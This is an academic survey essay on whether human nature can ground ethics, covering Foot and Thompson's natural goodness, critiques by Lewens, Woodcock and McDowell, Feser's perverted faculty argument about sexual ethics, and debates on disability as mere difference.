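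Mameli and Nathan want to keep the concept of human nature, though they grant many of the objections to it. Nathan thinks the concept marks out a subject for investigation and resists definition, but he also thinks debates about equality or enhancement can't start without it. Lewens replies that we can discuss whether to alter people's attention span, empathy or fitness without mentioning human nature. He thinks we might do better that way, because we would have to say which people we meant to change and how.

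Mameli takes human nature to consist of our important traits and differences, and thinks that talking about it brings knowledge about people into debates about how they should live. Lewens agrees that those debates need such knowledge but suggests that "the human condition" might be a better term than "human nature". Mameli's account poses a larger problem for anyone seeking a moral standard, because it counts traits as important for their bearing on our social and political projects. We therefore need the projects before we can say what our nature is. Knowledge of that nature can help us carry out the projects but can't justify them.

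### Life forms in biology and in history

Foot and Thompson's defenders reply that biologists already rely on a standard. In *Are life forms real?*, Lockhart and Lott (2024) chose a recent article from the journal *Cell* more or less at random. The article describes the mesh of proteins that supports the membrane of red blood cells from domestic pigs, and explains what each part does. If a disease deformed the mesh in 99% of pigs, the researchers would have no reason to retract their findings. Similarly, a book on monarch butterflies states that all monarchs go through five larval stages, and then reports that over 90% die as eggs or larvae.

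So Lockhart and Lott don't regard life forms as a rival hypothesis to evolution. In the seventeenth century, William Harvey could say that the heart's function was to pump blood without knowing about natural selection. Evolution explains how there came to be animals with hearts, and a description of their life form states what hearts do in those animals' lives. This partly answers Sober. A fly born without a gut has something wrong with it, as any physiologist would say, even though there may be no correct number of bristles for a fly.

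This argument supports only part of what Foot needs. When physiologists call something a defect, they mean that a part isn't doing its job of helping the organism survive or reproduce. They don't add that the organism has a reason to be otherwise. Lockhart and Lott claim only to have removed some objections to the approach, and they accept that they haven't shown it to be a convincing basis for ethics.

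Another worry is that species change, while morality seems to need something fixed. Bernard Williams compared Aristotle's list of virtues with any list we might make now, and doubted that human nature could demand one kind of life at all times. Congdon (2023), in *Changing Our Nature*, thinks that many people on both sides assume that objective moral standards would have to be unchangeable. He calls this the immutability thesis and rejects it. We judge an owl's eyes by how owls live now, not by what their ancestors were like or how we feel about owls. For Congdon, a moral standard is objective if it constrains us whether or not we chose it, and a standard that has changed over time can still do that. Foot herself said that promising would matter differently if people could bind one another's wills with a mind-control device.

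Congdon also thinks that people can change the human life form by how they describe it. Two friends who try to say what their friendship means to them may deepen it, whereas scientists didn't alter the microbes in our bodies by naming them the "microbiome". The friends can also get their friendship wrong. Congdon sees something similar in the struggle against the oppression of women. New terms such as "sexual harassment" and "marital rape" named wrongs that already existed, and the same struggle helped people develop new ways of living well.

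Congdon argues convincingly that a standard can be objective and still change. The right dose of a medicine depends on the patient's weight, and there is still a right dose after the patient gains ten kilos. It is harder to see how we could use a changing standard to judge which changes to welcome. Suppose a society trained its members so thoroughly to accept humiliation that they no longer minded it. Congdon can say that this society has misunderstood human beings, because he thinks descriptions of our life form must fit what people need to survive and flourish. But then those needs seem to be what justifies his criticism, and a sceptic can appeal to them too. His view also gives little support to anyone who wants to preserve human nature, since a changed life form would have the same authority over our descendants as ours has over us.

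### Whether life forms are real

Lewens's *Species natures* raises two difficulties for Foot and Thompson that don't depend on anything special about human beings. The first is that the facts don't seem to settle what a life form includes. Foot and Thompson say that neither statistics nor evolutionary history makes a natural-historical judgment true, so Lewens asks what does. Suppose one person says that the human being lives to 110 and another says 60. Pointing out that hardly anyone reaches 110 doesn't refute the first person, because on Foot and Thompson's view "the mayfly breeds" is true even though most mayflies die before they can breed.

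Lockhart and Lott answer that some judgments about a life form specify a range. Sea otters have between 600,000 and a million hairs per square inch. An otter with 900,000 is sound, but one with 100,000 is defective and presumably couldn't keep warm. Similarly, they say, the human being doesn't live to one particular age. The range works for the otter because the need for warmth sets a lower limit, but nothing comparable sets an upper limit to a human life. So we can't tell from their answer whether living to 150 would depart from the human form or just be an unusually long example of it.

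Lewens also imagines two naturalists who disagree about whether killing newborns is characteristic of chimpanzees. Each could dismiss contrary observations as malfunctions. Lockhart and Lott reply that the naturalists should keep watching. In 2020, Lowe and colleagues published an analysis of 24 years of records from a community in Uganda's Budongo Forest, where infanticide was common. They tested four explanations. If chimpanzees killed infants for meat, they should eat the whole body. If males killed so that they could mate sooner with the mothers, who don't ovulate while nursing, they should spare their own offspring and leave the mothers unhurt. The evidence best supported the mating explanation.

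That answer works for chimpanzees because the researchers could assume that a behaviour has a role in chimpanzee life if it helps chimpanzees survive or reproduce. People who disagree about how human beings should live don't take the same thing for granted about human life, and Hursthouse denies that our characteristic way of living is whatever serves survival and reproduction. Their disagreement is partly about which ends belong to human life, and further observation may not resolve it.

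The other difficulty Lewens raises is that life forms might be indispensable without being real. He describes an embryologist who finds that many sperm and eggs never combine, many embryos die early, and others develop in different ways. She can't explain every case, so she treats certain outcomes as the proper end of development and organises her research around them. Similarly, a navigator needs a line of zero longitude, though nothing in the sea marks where it runs. Lewens calls this view Kantian projectivism, because it holds that we project life forms onto nature to make sense of it.

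Lockhart and Lott object that the embryologist has relied on a life form from the start. By calling the cells sperm and eggs, she has already assigned them a role in how the species reproduces. So she can't first observe organisms without relying on a life form and then project one onto them. They think a consistent projectivist would have to say that the difference between a plant and a rock is also a projection. They admit that Foot and Thompson may have no argument against this extreme view, but they see no reason to accept it.

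A less extreme view accepts that zebras are real, that they keep themselves alive, and that their kidneys help them do it, but doubts that there is one correct account of how *the zebra* lives. A zebra with failing kidneys would then be ill because of what was happening inside it. Moosavi's proposal about the hopping goat suggests a view like this. Lockhart and Lott would reply that nobody could recognise a kidney without some idea of how such animals work. That may be true, but what we need in order to recognise an illness need not be what makes the animal ill. If it isn't, the species doesn't set the standard for its members, even in physiology.

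### How people think about natures

We may also find life forms obvious because of how our minds work. Psychologists use the term "folk essentialism" for the tendency to think that each kind of living thing has a hidden inner nature that makes it what it is. In 1991, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman told four-year-olds about young animals that grew up among another species, such as a calf that lived with pigs and never saw other cows. They asked whether it would moo or oink and whether its tail would be straight or curly. The children mostly expected it to turn out like a cow.

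Children who expect an animal to take after its own kind are responding to a real pattern, even if they are wrong to imagine a hidden essence behind it. In 1931, Luella and Winthrop Kellogg took in a seven-month-old chimpanzee called Gua and raised her alongside their ten-month-old son, Donald. This experiment and later ones like it showed that living with people can change a chimpanzee's behaviour considerably, but never enough to make it resemble a human child's.

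Other experiments show how the tendency can mislead. In a study published in 2009, Paul Griffiths, Machery and Stefan Linquist asked people to read descriptions of a bird's song. The descriptions varied in whether a male's song depended on what he had heard when young, whether all males of the species sang alike, and whether the song had a function such as attracting mates. Participants agreed more strongly that the song was innate if it didn't depend on experience, but also if all the males sang alike. Yet a trait can be typical without being inborn, like the belief that water is wet, which people learn. Inborn traits can also vary from person to person, as eye colour does.

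In 2011 the same three researchers and Karola Stotz compared the word "innate" with the phrases "in its DNA" and "part of its nature". People without training in biology didn't treat the three as equivalent, but they took both "innate" and "in its DNA" to imply that a trait was typical of the species. Lewens cites this work as a reason to be wary of talking about natures at all.

These findings are a good reason to distrust arguments that infer that a trait is inborn because it is typical, or the reverse. They are less of a problem for Thompson, whose life form isn't something hidden inside the animal. A life form doesn't have to be inborn either, since Foot counts promising as part of human life although every child has to learn it. But the findings weaken any argument that life forms must be real because we can't help thinking in terms of them, since people may think this way whether or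 not life forms exist.

People in many cultures seem to attribute essences to other species, but Machery thinks they have more often stressed the differences between human groups than what all humans share. European and American scientists of the late nineteenth century, for example, produced elaborate racial classifications. So the belief in a single human nature may be less instinctive than the belief that cows and pigs have essences.

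### What would settle the question

Biologists could help to settle whether biology needs life forms. If someone rewrote a physiology textbook using only chemistry, statistics and the history of natural selection, and left out nothing readers wanted to know about hearts and kidneys, Lockhart and Lott would be wrong to think that biologists can't describe living things without life forms. Lewens doesn't rely on such a rewrite being possible. If repeated attempts failed, we would have better reason to believe in life forms, at least as standards for organs.

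We need a different test of whether the human life form can guide conduct. We could take a trait whose place in human life is disputed, such as wariness of strangers, and ask what discovery would show both sides whether it was a defect. Evidence that it made people miserable or unjust wouldn't be enough, because sceptics already accept misery and injustice as reasons against it. The discovery would have to show that wariness was out of place in a human life, and that this was a reason to want to be rid of it even if nobody was worse off for having it. Thompson might say that we would know this from inside, as human beings, and not by observation. But both sides of the dispute are human beings, so each could claim to know this from inside.

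## Whether a standard drawn from nature approves what is wrong

Even if everyone agreed that there is a human life form, it might still be a bad guide to living. Throughout recorded history, people have fought over status, favoured their own group and kept women subordinate, so anyone who takes nature as a standard may have to approve of these things. Critics also make the logical objection that we cannot infer how people ought to live from any description of how they do live. This objection would apply even if human beings had always been gentle and fair.

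### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then, without explanation, start telling us what ought to be. He thought they owed their readers a reason for the change. Baertschi (2011), in *The Argument of Ethical Naturalism*, gives a simple example of such an inference:

- Every human being desires to be happy.
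- So society ought to promote the happiness of every human being.

The conclusion contains an "ought" that the premise does not account for. We can repair the inference by adding the premise that we ought to satisfy human desires, but then we have to defend that premise, and the desires of a sadist make it doubtful.

Hume's point is only that purely descriptive premises don't entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Facts can still matter to morality, as the fact that a mushroom is poisonous matters to a cook who already has reason not to kill her guests. Hume's point also leaves open that there are moral truths. The philosopher Charles Pigden observes that we can't validly draw conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, but that doesn't mean there are no hedgehogs.

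Baertschi thinks naturalists are no worse off than anyone else, because defenders of every moral theory eventually cite some fact, such as that God commanded something, that people agreed to it, or that we feel sympathy for one another. He admits that this reply can't show that naturalism is correct. But it does challenge critics who assume that their own starting point needs no defence.

G. E. Moore's argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903) is about definitions. If "good" meant "pleasant", anyone who understood the words would know that a pleasant thing is good, just as they know that a bachelor is unmarried. But whether a pleasant thing is good seems to be an open question. Bloomfield recalls in *Function, Fitness, Flourishing* that one of Moore's targets was the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who equated "better" with "more evolved". A tapeworm may be highly evolved for life in a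 gut, but we can still ask whether that is a good thing.

Moore's argument shows at most that "good" doesn't mean the same as "pleasant" or "more evolved". Goodness could still turn out to be a natural property. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone could have known that it was H2O, so whether it was H2O was an open question for them, even though it had been H2O all along. The argument therefore counts against definitions of "good", but not against claims to have discovered what goodness consists in.

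Foot and Thompson have a further defence, because their premises already contain evaluations. Lockhart and Lott point out that a vet who says a monkey is missing a leg implies that it ought to have another. On Moosavi's reading, Foot and Thompson never needed neutral premises. The Catholic philosopher Edward Feser goes further and denies that any description of nature is neutral. His *In Defense of the Perverted Faculty Argument* (2015) compares a triangle scribbled on the seat of a moving bus with one drawn carefully with a ruler. Feser says that the second is a better triangle and that this follows from what a triangle is.

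An argument that starts with evaluations can reach an evaluative conclusion without breaking Hume's rule, but it needs another premise to show that anyone has a reason to act on that conclusion. Nobody has a reason to straighten the triangle on the bus seat, and the monkey has no reason to grow a leg. If keeping promises belongs to the human life form, a man who breaks his promises is defective, but it doesn't follow that he has a reason to keep them. He can also ask what is good about being a sound specimen, which is a version of Moore's question.

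Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, deny that Foot believes in a duty to be a good human being, which critics often assume she uses to fill this gap. On her account the man is simply reasoning badly, because someone who reasons well treats a promise as a reason to act. If she is right, she escapes the logical complaint. But she must then explain how we know what good human reasoning is, and the moral complaint applies to that explanation.

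### Woodcock's dilemma

Scott Woodcock (2006), in *Philippa Foot's Virtue Ethics Has an Achilles' Heel*, presents the moral complaint as a dilemma. If Foot takes her standard from the way human beings actually live, she will have to endorse some clearly objectionable conclusions. If she leaves out the nasty parts of human life, she is relying on an independent moral view, rather than on human nature, to avoid those conclusions.

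Partiality is one example. Suppose that people everywhere favour their own group, and that groups whose members did so have lasted longer. Foot calls a wolf defective if it eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt. By the same standard, a woman who cares as much about foreigners as about her neighbours would seem to be a defective human being. Foot could answer that justice sometimes requires impartiality. But then she is using her view of justice to decide what counts as part of the human form.

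The philosopher Julia Annas raised a similar worry about women, which Allodi (2019) sets out in steps in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the analogy between moral judgments...*. The argument is that reproduction is part of the human life cycle and weighs more heavily on women than on men, so women's lives should be narrower, and a woman who refuses to narrow hers is defective. Annas and the people she criticises have no doubt that this conclusion is wrong, but she asks whether their theory entitles them to reject it.

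Foot rejected conclusions of this kind. She thought, for example, that the demands of a person's work could be a good reason to have no family. A lioness that neglects her cubs has no such excuse, because lionesses don't act on reasons. Humans do differ from lionesses in this way, but that doesn't settle which reasons are good. A traditionalist who thinks that a career is a poor reason for a woman to remain childless can accept everything Foot says about lionesses and oaks.

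Jordan (2017), in *Philippa Foot's So-called Achilles' Heel*, accepts that Foot ends up with a standard that doesn't come from what is typical of human beings, but he doesn't think this damages her view. It would be a fault only if she were trying to justify a particular conception of human goodness, and on his reading she isn't. Similarly, a philosopher of mathematics can explain what a proof is without proving any theorems. This reading frees Foot from the dilemma, but it also means that her account doesn't settle whether partiality is a virtue or what a woman owes her family.

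### The elephant seals

William FitzPatrick's *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000) contains the best-known biological version of the complaint. Male elephant seals fight one another for sole control of a group of females, who mate only with the dominant male. The fights injure many males and kill some. Yet the disposition to fight has a biological function, because males that fight have left more offspring than males that don't, which has spread the genes behind the behaviour. According to Moosavi's *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, FitzPatrick thinks that the ultimate function of every part and habit of an organism is to help its genes replicate, and that the organism's welfare is a separate matter.

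If so, a judgment about what a trait is for doesn't tell us what is good for the animal, let alone what is morally good. Suppose violence towards rivals had helped men to father more children. On FitzPatrick's account, a man who beat his rivals would be functioning well, and one who left them alone might not be. Nobody in this debate wants to call the first man virtuous, so Foot needs a different idea of function.

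Lott (2012), in *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?*, defends her idea and argues that an evolutionary account of living things can't replace judgments about life forms. He also questions the seal example. Reproducing is part of how a seal flourishes, so a painful fight may still contribute to its flourishing. This is a fair point about the seals, but FitzPatrick has a better example in ants. Queens and their sterile workers struggle over the colony's ratio of males to females, and this behaviour has an evolutionary function even though it doesn't give either the individual or the colony more offspring.

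John Hacker-Wright replies more generally that Foot's idea of function belongs to a logical theory about what we must think in order to recognise something as an organism, and so doesn't compete with what biologists discover. Moosavi objects that our ordinary way of thinking about animals could be mistaken. People ordinarily assume that a moving object needs something to keep pushing it, and physicists have shown that it doesn't. If biologists have no use for Foot's idea of function, we have less reason to believe that it captures anything about oaks and seals, or that morality has much in common with botany.

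So Moosavi looks for the idea within biology. Some biological explanations describe how a part helps to keep the organism going now, whatever the history of its genes. A heart has such a function because it circulates blood, which keeps the animal alive. She argues that biologists can't identify these functions without some conception of what doing well is for that kind of organism. In people with Laron syndrome, for instance, cells don't respond properly to growth hormone. This helps these people survive in some respects, but it also stunts their growth. We don't say that their cells work better than other people's, so survival alone can't be the test of how well a part works.

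If Moosavi is right, scientists already make evaluations of the same form as Foot's. But she doesn't think they can determine what human flourishing is, because it includes reasoning well about what to do. Lott holds that we know what it is through practical wisdom, not science, and Hacker-Wright holds that we know it by interpreting ourselves. On these views, the violent man isn't flourishing, because flourishing requires virtue. But someone who admires him will have a different view of what practical wisdom is, and nothing Moosavi says about hearts or hormones would show the admirer that this view is wrong.

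The philosopher Jay Odenbaugh argues that Foot's defenders can't keep both their naturalism and their morality, though he doesn't accuse them of believing in outdated essences. He says a naturalist should understand functions as the effects that explain why traits spread, and that the resulting standard conflicts with moral judgments we would keep on reflection. Including customs that spread through learning doesn't remove the conflict. If a brutal way of bringing up boys spread because it produced soldiers who conquered the neighbours, producing such soldiers would be its function. Moosavi can answer that Odenbaugh considers only functions that depend on a history of selection. That is a good answer to his claim about functions, but she avoids his moral conclusion only by drawing on a conception of human flourishing that doesn't come from biology.

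### A wolf that can reason

John McDowell's "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995) shows why nature wouldn't be a good enough guide even without violent seals and oppressive customs. McDowell starts with cooperation, which most of us approve of. Wolves need to hunt together, but he imagines one wolf that acquires the power to reason. This wolf can step back from his urge to join the hunt and consider alternatives, such as letting the others run down the prey and then taking his share.

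Telling a wolf who can reason that wolves need to cooperate won't settle whether he should. It is true of wolves in general, but this wolf may eat well without exerting himself. Even if cooperating benefited him, he could ask whether the benefit was worth the trouble. In the same way, McDowell says, our natural need for the virtues "does not cut any ice" with someone who doubts that reason requires them. If a creature can ask why it should live as its kind does, pointing out that its kind lives that way doesn't give it an answer it can recognise as a reason.

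McDowell allows that the wolf, or a person in his position, may have reason to cooperate. He thinks a good upbringing gives people a "second nature", which enables them to notice reasons others miss. A girl who has learned to be kind sees that a classmate's embarrassment is a reason to change the subject, without working this out from facts about the human species. She can't prove it to someone who lacks her upbringing. On this view, human nature makes ethics possible, since only animals that can learn from others acquire a second nature, but it doesn't determine which lessons they should learn.

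Martha Nussbaum openly accepts the second half of Woodcock's dilemma. In a 1995 essay on Aristotle and the foundations of ethics, she argues that claims about human nature are ethical claims from the start. When we ask what belongs to our nature, she says, we are asking which abilities matter so much that we wouldn't count a life without them as human. We answer from our own experience and from stories about gods and beasts, not from biology. The ability to be cruel is as common as the ability to love, but she leaves cruelty off her list of central human abilities because she doesn't think it valuable.

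An example she takes from Plato shows how such an argument can change someone's mind. Protarchus, a young man, says that he would be content with a life of pleasure alone. Socrates asks whether he would still want it without memory, thought or knowledge, so that he couldn't even tell that he was enjoying himself. That would be the life of a mollusc, and Protarchus gives up his claim. He has discovered that he cares about thinking more than he realised, though he hasn't learned anything new about the human species.

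Nussbaum declares her values at the outset, so Woodcock can't accuse her of introducing them without saying so. But she can't use human nature to defend those values against someone who doesn't share them. If Protarchus had said that the mollusc's life sounded delightful, she could have called it less than human, and he could have agreed and still wanted it. Nussbaum uses "human" to say which abilities we value most, and the sceptic about human nature may not object to that.

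### Are homosexual acts wrong because they are unnatural?

An old dispute about sexual ethics shows what happens when people let natural function settle a moral question. Before the 1960s, Catholic moralists often argued that certain sexual acts are wrong because they misuse, or "pervert", a human faculty. Feser has revived the argument and also applies it to contraception, masturbation and bestiality.

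1. If a rational being has a faculty by nature, and has it in order to pursue a certain end, then it can't be good for that being to use the faculty in a way contrary to the end.
2. Our sexual faculties exist for procreation and for uniting a couple emotionally.
3. So it can't be good for us to use them in a way contrary to those ends.
4. Homosexual acts use them in such a way.
5. So homosexual acts can't be good for us.
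6. It can be rational to do something only if it is in some way good for us, and never if it frustrates our good.
7. So homosexual acts can't be rational.

The first premise comes from Feser's Aristotelian view that a thing's good lies in achieving the ends its nature gives it. To support the second, he says that sex is pleasurable so that animals will mate, and that human children need years of care from parents who stay together. He thinks sexual desire is naturally directed towards the opposite sex, emotionally as well as physically, so he claims that homosexual acts frustrate both ends.

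It matters that the first premise has no exceptions. Feser considers a devout Mormon couple with nine children who have occasionally used contraception to space the births or to protect the wife's health. Over their lives, they have plainly served both ends of sex. They haven't violated a general recommendation to respect those ends, so to condemn their use of contraception he needs a principle that applies to each act.

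That principle seems open to obvious counterexamples, many of them from the Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez. Feser replies by distinguishing a use that is merely *other than* a faculty's end from one that is *contrary to* it.

- *Chewing gum* uses the mouth for something other than nutrition, but doesn't stop anyone from being nourished.
- *Earplugs* block hearing, but serve a person's natural ends by protecting the ears and allowing sleep.
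- *Walking on one's hands* frustrates nothing, because hands are general-purpose organs.
- *Antiperspirant and breast pumps* affect processes that go on continuously. Stopping a little sweat or discarding some milk doesn't defeat the process as a whole, whereas each sexual act has a definite end point.
- *Removing a diseased womb* is permissible because organs exist for the sake of the whole person, and an organ that a surgeon has removed isn't in use.
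- *Sex between infertile spouses* is permissible because they only foresee that no child will result and do nothing to prevent it.

Feser also accepts that some frustrations of a natural end are trivial. Cleaning too much wax out of one's ears, for example, is a minor lapse in prudence. A counterexample would have to frustrate a faculty's end without being bad for the person in any way, and he thinks there can't be one.

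These answers are more careful than many critics allow, but some create new difficulties. Feser says that sex between a couple past childbearing age is still of a kind that would lead to conception if their organs were in good working order. But a woman's ovaries normally stop releasing eggs at around fifty. On Boorse's account, which compares people with others of the same age and sex, it is normal for a woman of sixty to be unable to conceive. To call her organs "worn out", Feser has to compare them with a younger woman's and explain why that is the right comparison.

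The principle also condemns some acts that aren't sexual. Feser (2017), in *How to be a pervert*, says that lying is contrary to the end of our power to communicate, which is to convey truth. It would follow that lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding can't be a good use of speech. Many people would regard this lie as the counterexample Feser says can't exist, since it frustrates that end and yet seems to be what a good person would do.

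Feser compares misusing a faculty to saying "I am not uttering any words". Saying the sentence makes it false, and Feser thinks someone who uses a faculty while blocking its end similarly works against himself. He offers the comparison only as an illustration, and it isn't a close one. The speaker fails to say anything true, whereas two men who have sex to express their love may fully succeed in what they set out to do. They act against themselves only if the ends of their organs count as their own ends, and the first premise was supposed to establish that they do.

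Someone can reject that premise and still believe in natural goodness. *Natural Goodness, Sex, and the Perverted Faculty Argument* (2021) draws on Foot and Geach to argue that Feser overlooks the extent to which natural goodness depends on the species. What is good in a part or activity depends on its role in the life of that kind of creature, and the paper concludes that some sexual acts that can't lead to conception contribute to human flourishing. This is plausible, since sex helps to hold couples together and most human sex doesn't produce a child. So two philosophers can both take their standard from human nature and reach opposite conclusions about the same act.

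Discoveries about the causes of homosexuality wouldn't settle the matter for either of them. The philosopher Tristram Engelhardt, whom Baertschi quotes, asked how anyone could call homosexuality unnatural on non-religious grounds if evolution might have produced genes for it. Feser replies that a clubfoot can also be inborn and is still a defect. He is right that an inborn trait can be a defect, but the comparison assumes that homosexual desire is one. A clubfoot makes walking painful or difficult. Feser would have to point to something comparable that goes wrong in the life of a contented gay couple.

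Hursthouse seems to face the same problem, because one of her four ends is the continuance of the species. The philosopher Brad Hooker suggested that this would make homosexuality a vice. Hursthouse (2009), in *Virtue Ethics vs. Rule-Consequentialism*, replies that virtues and vices are character traits, and homosexuality isn't a character trait. A gay man can be faithful or unfaithful, generous or selfish, and her theory assesses these traits. This reply blocks Hooker's conclusion but doesn't by itself settle how to judge particular acts. It does suggest asking whether they are unkind, dishonest or intemperate, and many homosexual acts are none of these.

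Grisez and John Finnis, who founded the "new" natural law theory, reject Feser's kind of argument but do not approve of homosexual acts. Finnis called it "ridiculous", and Grisez complained that its defenders had "exposed Catholic moral thought to endless ridicule". They respect Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". On their view, anyone who has wondered about something can see directly that knowing the answer would be worthwhile, without inferring that knowledge is good from natural human curiosity. Other basic goods, such as life and friendship, are equally evident to practical reason, and moral norms tell us how to respect them. *The underlying assumptions of Germain Grisez's critique* (2020) links Grisez's approach to Pragmatism and says that it leaves the natural order without moral relevance.

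Finnis and Grisez condemn homosexual acts because they think sex is good only when it makes a couple one in the way that marriage does. Feser asks why a same-sex couple can't be one in this way, given that their bodies are as close and their affection may be as strong. He thinks the only possible answer is that their union isn't of the reproductive kind, in which case Finnis and Grisez are relying on natural function after all. This challenge is serious, but someone could respond to it without adopting Feser's position. If they found friendship and lifelong commitment evidently good, and saw no independent reason to care whether organs fulfill a reproductive function, they could keep Finnis and Grisez's method and drop their conclusion.

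### Mutants, aliens and a murderer

Defenders of Foot often answer Woodcock's dilemma by stressing that we interpret the human life form rather than simply observe it. Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, argues that this answer creates other problems, and gives three cases in which it is unclear whose standard applies.

The first difficulty concerns mutants. Every trait that is now typical of a species was once new. The first ancestors of the emu with shrunken wings were unusual among birds that flew, as was the first human being with an unusual capacity for sympathy among humans. It seems wrong to call these individuals defective for having traits that we consider good in their descendants. Foot appears to have thought that the standard belongs to a species at a particular time, which would make them defective. Woodcock says her defenders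 can give a better answer by revising their picture of the life form. If we think of the emu as a bird that runs, small wings make sense because they save resources it would otherwise use on larger ones.

Rational aliens are a problem for Foot because her norms are for human beings. If visitors from another planet reasoned as we do, it would be strange if she could say nothing about whether they ought to be honest. She could say that justice binds every rational being, but that would make her a Kantian, and her discussion of oaks and wolves would be unnecessary. Or she could say that each species has its own norms of practical reason, which will probably overlap if the species live in similar ways. Woodcock thinks this second answer is good enough, although it leaves open the possibility that some rational species' norms might not include justice.

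Woodcock uses Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon* (1981), to argue that the two answers don't fit together. Dolarhyde believes that he is turning into the dragon of a William Blake painting and that his victims should be in awe of him. He no longer sees himself as a man, so he doesn't consider himself a bad one. Woodcock asks what entitles Foot to judge Dolarhyde by human standards if each life form has its own norms and we decide how to describe a life form. Foot could point to his genes and anatomy, but her defenders have insisted that such facts don't determine the norms. A Kantian doesn't have this difficulty, since Dolarhyde is still a rational agent whatever he thinks he is.

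Foot's defenders can reasonably answer the point about species membership. Facts about descent can determine that Dolarhyde is human even if they don't determine how human beings should live. He had human parents, and he can't leave the species by changing his opinion of himself. Groll and Lott say that learning about a life form takes fieldwork, so they wouldn't accept a species that Dolarhyde had made up for himself.

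But suppose his taste for killing came from a new mutation. We would still call him defective, yet we welcome the mutant who has more sympathy, though both differ from the people around them. Waiting to see which trait spreads wouldn't settle the matter, because cruelty might spread. We seem to revise our picture of the human form to include sympathy because we already think sympathy is good. If so, the dilemma that Woodcock described in 2006 returns.

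### What each side would have to show

To answer Woodcock, Foot's defenders would need a case in which knowledge of the human form corrected a moral view that considerations of welfare, fairness or freedom had not, since a sceptic can appeal to those too. MacIntyre's argument from human dependence is perhaps their best candidate. Someone who prizes self-sufficiency might change his mind after noticing how much of every human life depends on other people's care. Critics will reply that he has learned what people need, and that needs would matter in any species. Defenders who follow Jordan or Nussbaum don't have to produce such a case, but they can't cite human nature as independent support for their moral views.

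For their part, the critics need to show that we can't tell a defect of human character from a sound trait without consulting moral views we already hold. The mutants are some evidence for this, and so is the fact that people who claim to know the human form disagree about sex in much the same ways as everybody else. Listing ugly facts about human history isn't enough, because Foot never claimed that whatever people commonly do is good.

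Suppose two couples have each been together for forty years. One is a man and a woman who could never conceive, and the other is two women. The couples are equally healthy, faithful and fond of each other, and each has raised two adopted children who are doing well. Feser must say that the women's sexual life contains something bad that the other couple's does not. To persuade anyone who doubts his first premise, he would have to say what it is without assuming that frustrating a natural end is bad for the person who does it.

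## Whether falling short of the species norm is a misfortune in itself

Even if the human norm can't determine how people should act, falling below it might still be bad for them. Most people think that blindness and severe intellectual disability are misfortunes, and both are naturally described as something not working as it should. Both also affect what people can enjoy, what they can do and how others treat them. To find out whether departing from the norm is bad in itself, we need cases where the departure or these effects are present, but not both.

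### Separating normality from well-being

Nora and Ruth have equally good lives by every ordinary measure, but only Nora lacks a sense that humans normally have. Someone may still think Nora is missing something, such as the smell of coffee or of a wet garden. But she would go without those smells whether or not other people could enjoy them. Suppose human beings had never been able to smell anything. Nora's life would be exactly the same, except that she would be normal. Her condition would be just as bad as before if it was bad because she couldn't smell coffee, but not if it was bad because she fell short of the human norm. Few people would say that this change made Nora better off.

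Defenders of the norm can point out that nobody pities Ruth for lacking a dolphin's sonar. Sonar would presumably bring new experiences too, so our pity seems to follow the norm. But we also tend to pity people for lacking what we would hate to lose, and none of us has sonar. If Ruth's neighbours all acquired it and talked about it constantly, we might begin to pity her, although she would be no further from the species norm than before.

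A loss can also lower a person's well-being while leaving them within the norm. Savulescu and Kahane (2011), in *Disability: a welfarist approach*, imagine a man whose IQ drops from 160 to 140 after heart surgery. He is still cleverer than about 98% of people, but if he is a professional mathematician, the loss may be devastating. They also discuss people who want a healthy leg amputated because they feel it doesn't belong to them. If their distress is severe and no therapy relieves it, amputation might improve their lives while taking them further from the norm. Savulescu and Kahane offer this as a hypothesis that needs evidence.

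When normality and well-being conflict in such cases, most of us probably care more about well-being. Normality may still count for something, because a large gain can hide a small loss. The amputee might be slightly worse off for having one leg but much better off for having peace of mind.

### Disability as a difference

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who has limited mobility, argues that a physical disability makes a person different but doesn't by itself make them worse off. She calls this the mere-difference view. She accepts that disabled people are now more likely to be poor and isolated, and that some disadvantages, such as her own difficulty with running and lifting, would remain in any society.

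Barnes, in *Disability, Minority, and Difference*, distinguishes local from overall quality of life. Getting up at six to exercise makes the early morning worse, but it may make a person's life better overall. Similarly, a gay man can't have a child who is biologically both his and his partner's, and may grieve over this, but we shouldn't infer that being gay makes his life worse overall. Barnes thinks the same is true of disability, and quotes disabled people who agree. Rebecca Atkinson, a writer who was slowly going blind, was inclined to refuse a cure because she felt her other senses were growing. The lawyer Harriet McBryde Johnson wrote of the sensual pleasure of driving her power chair through muggy streets.

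The philosopher Jeff McMahan objects that if each disability were neutral, a person who had all of them would be no worse off than anyone else, which is impossible to believe. Barnes replies that features can be harmless separately but harmful together. For example, a woman can be very tall or have tiny feet without harm, but with enough such features at once she might have trouble keeping her balance.

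McMahan had already granted that some things combine in this way. He thinks disabilities are different, because each has bad effects of its own that a person's remaining abilities usually make up for. A deaf person can read signs, for example, but not if she is also blind. Barnes can agree with much of this, since she thinks disabilities cause local harms and that these add up. She denies only that a single disability must leave someone worse off overall.

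Barnes's view therefore leaves some room for normality to matter in itself. She says it is compatible with the claim that a disability is the absence of something good in itself, such as one of the senses, because the disability may also bring other goods. A defender of the species norm could hold that Nora always loses something by falling short of it, and still agree with Barnes that Nora may be no worse off overall.

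### Whether it would be permissible to cause disability

The best-known objection to the mere-difference view, raised by McMahan, John Harris and Peter Singer, is that it would allow people to make others disabled. Suppose a pregnant woman takes a drug that makes her child deaf. The child never has to adjust to losing her hearing, so if deafness is only a difference, it is hard to say what the mother did wrong.

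Barnes's first answer was that parents have a duty to protect their children from serious harm, even if the harm is local and other benefits might outweigh it. Parents who refuse a polio vaccine on the grounds that disabled people can live well have still failed their child. This is convincing for polio, but Barnes thinks deafness involves little suffering, and that parents would have no duty to prevent it in a society that fully accommodated deaf people. It is then less clear why those parents shouldn't cause deafness.

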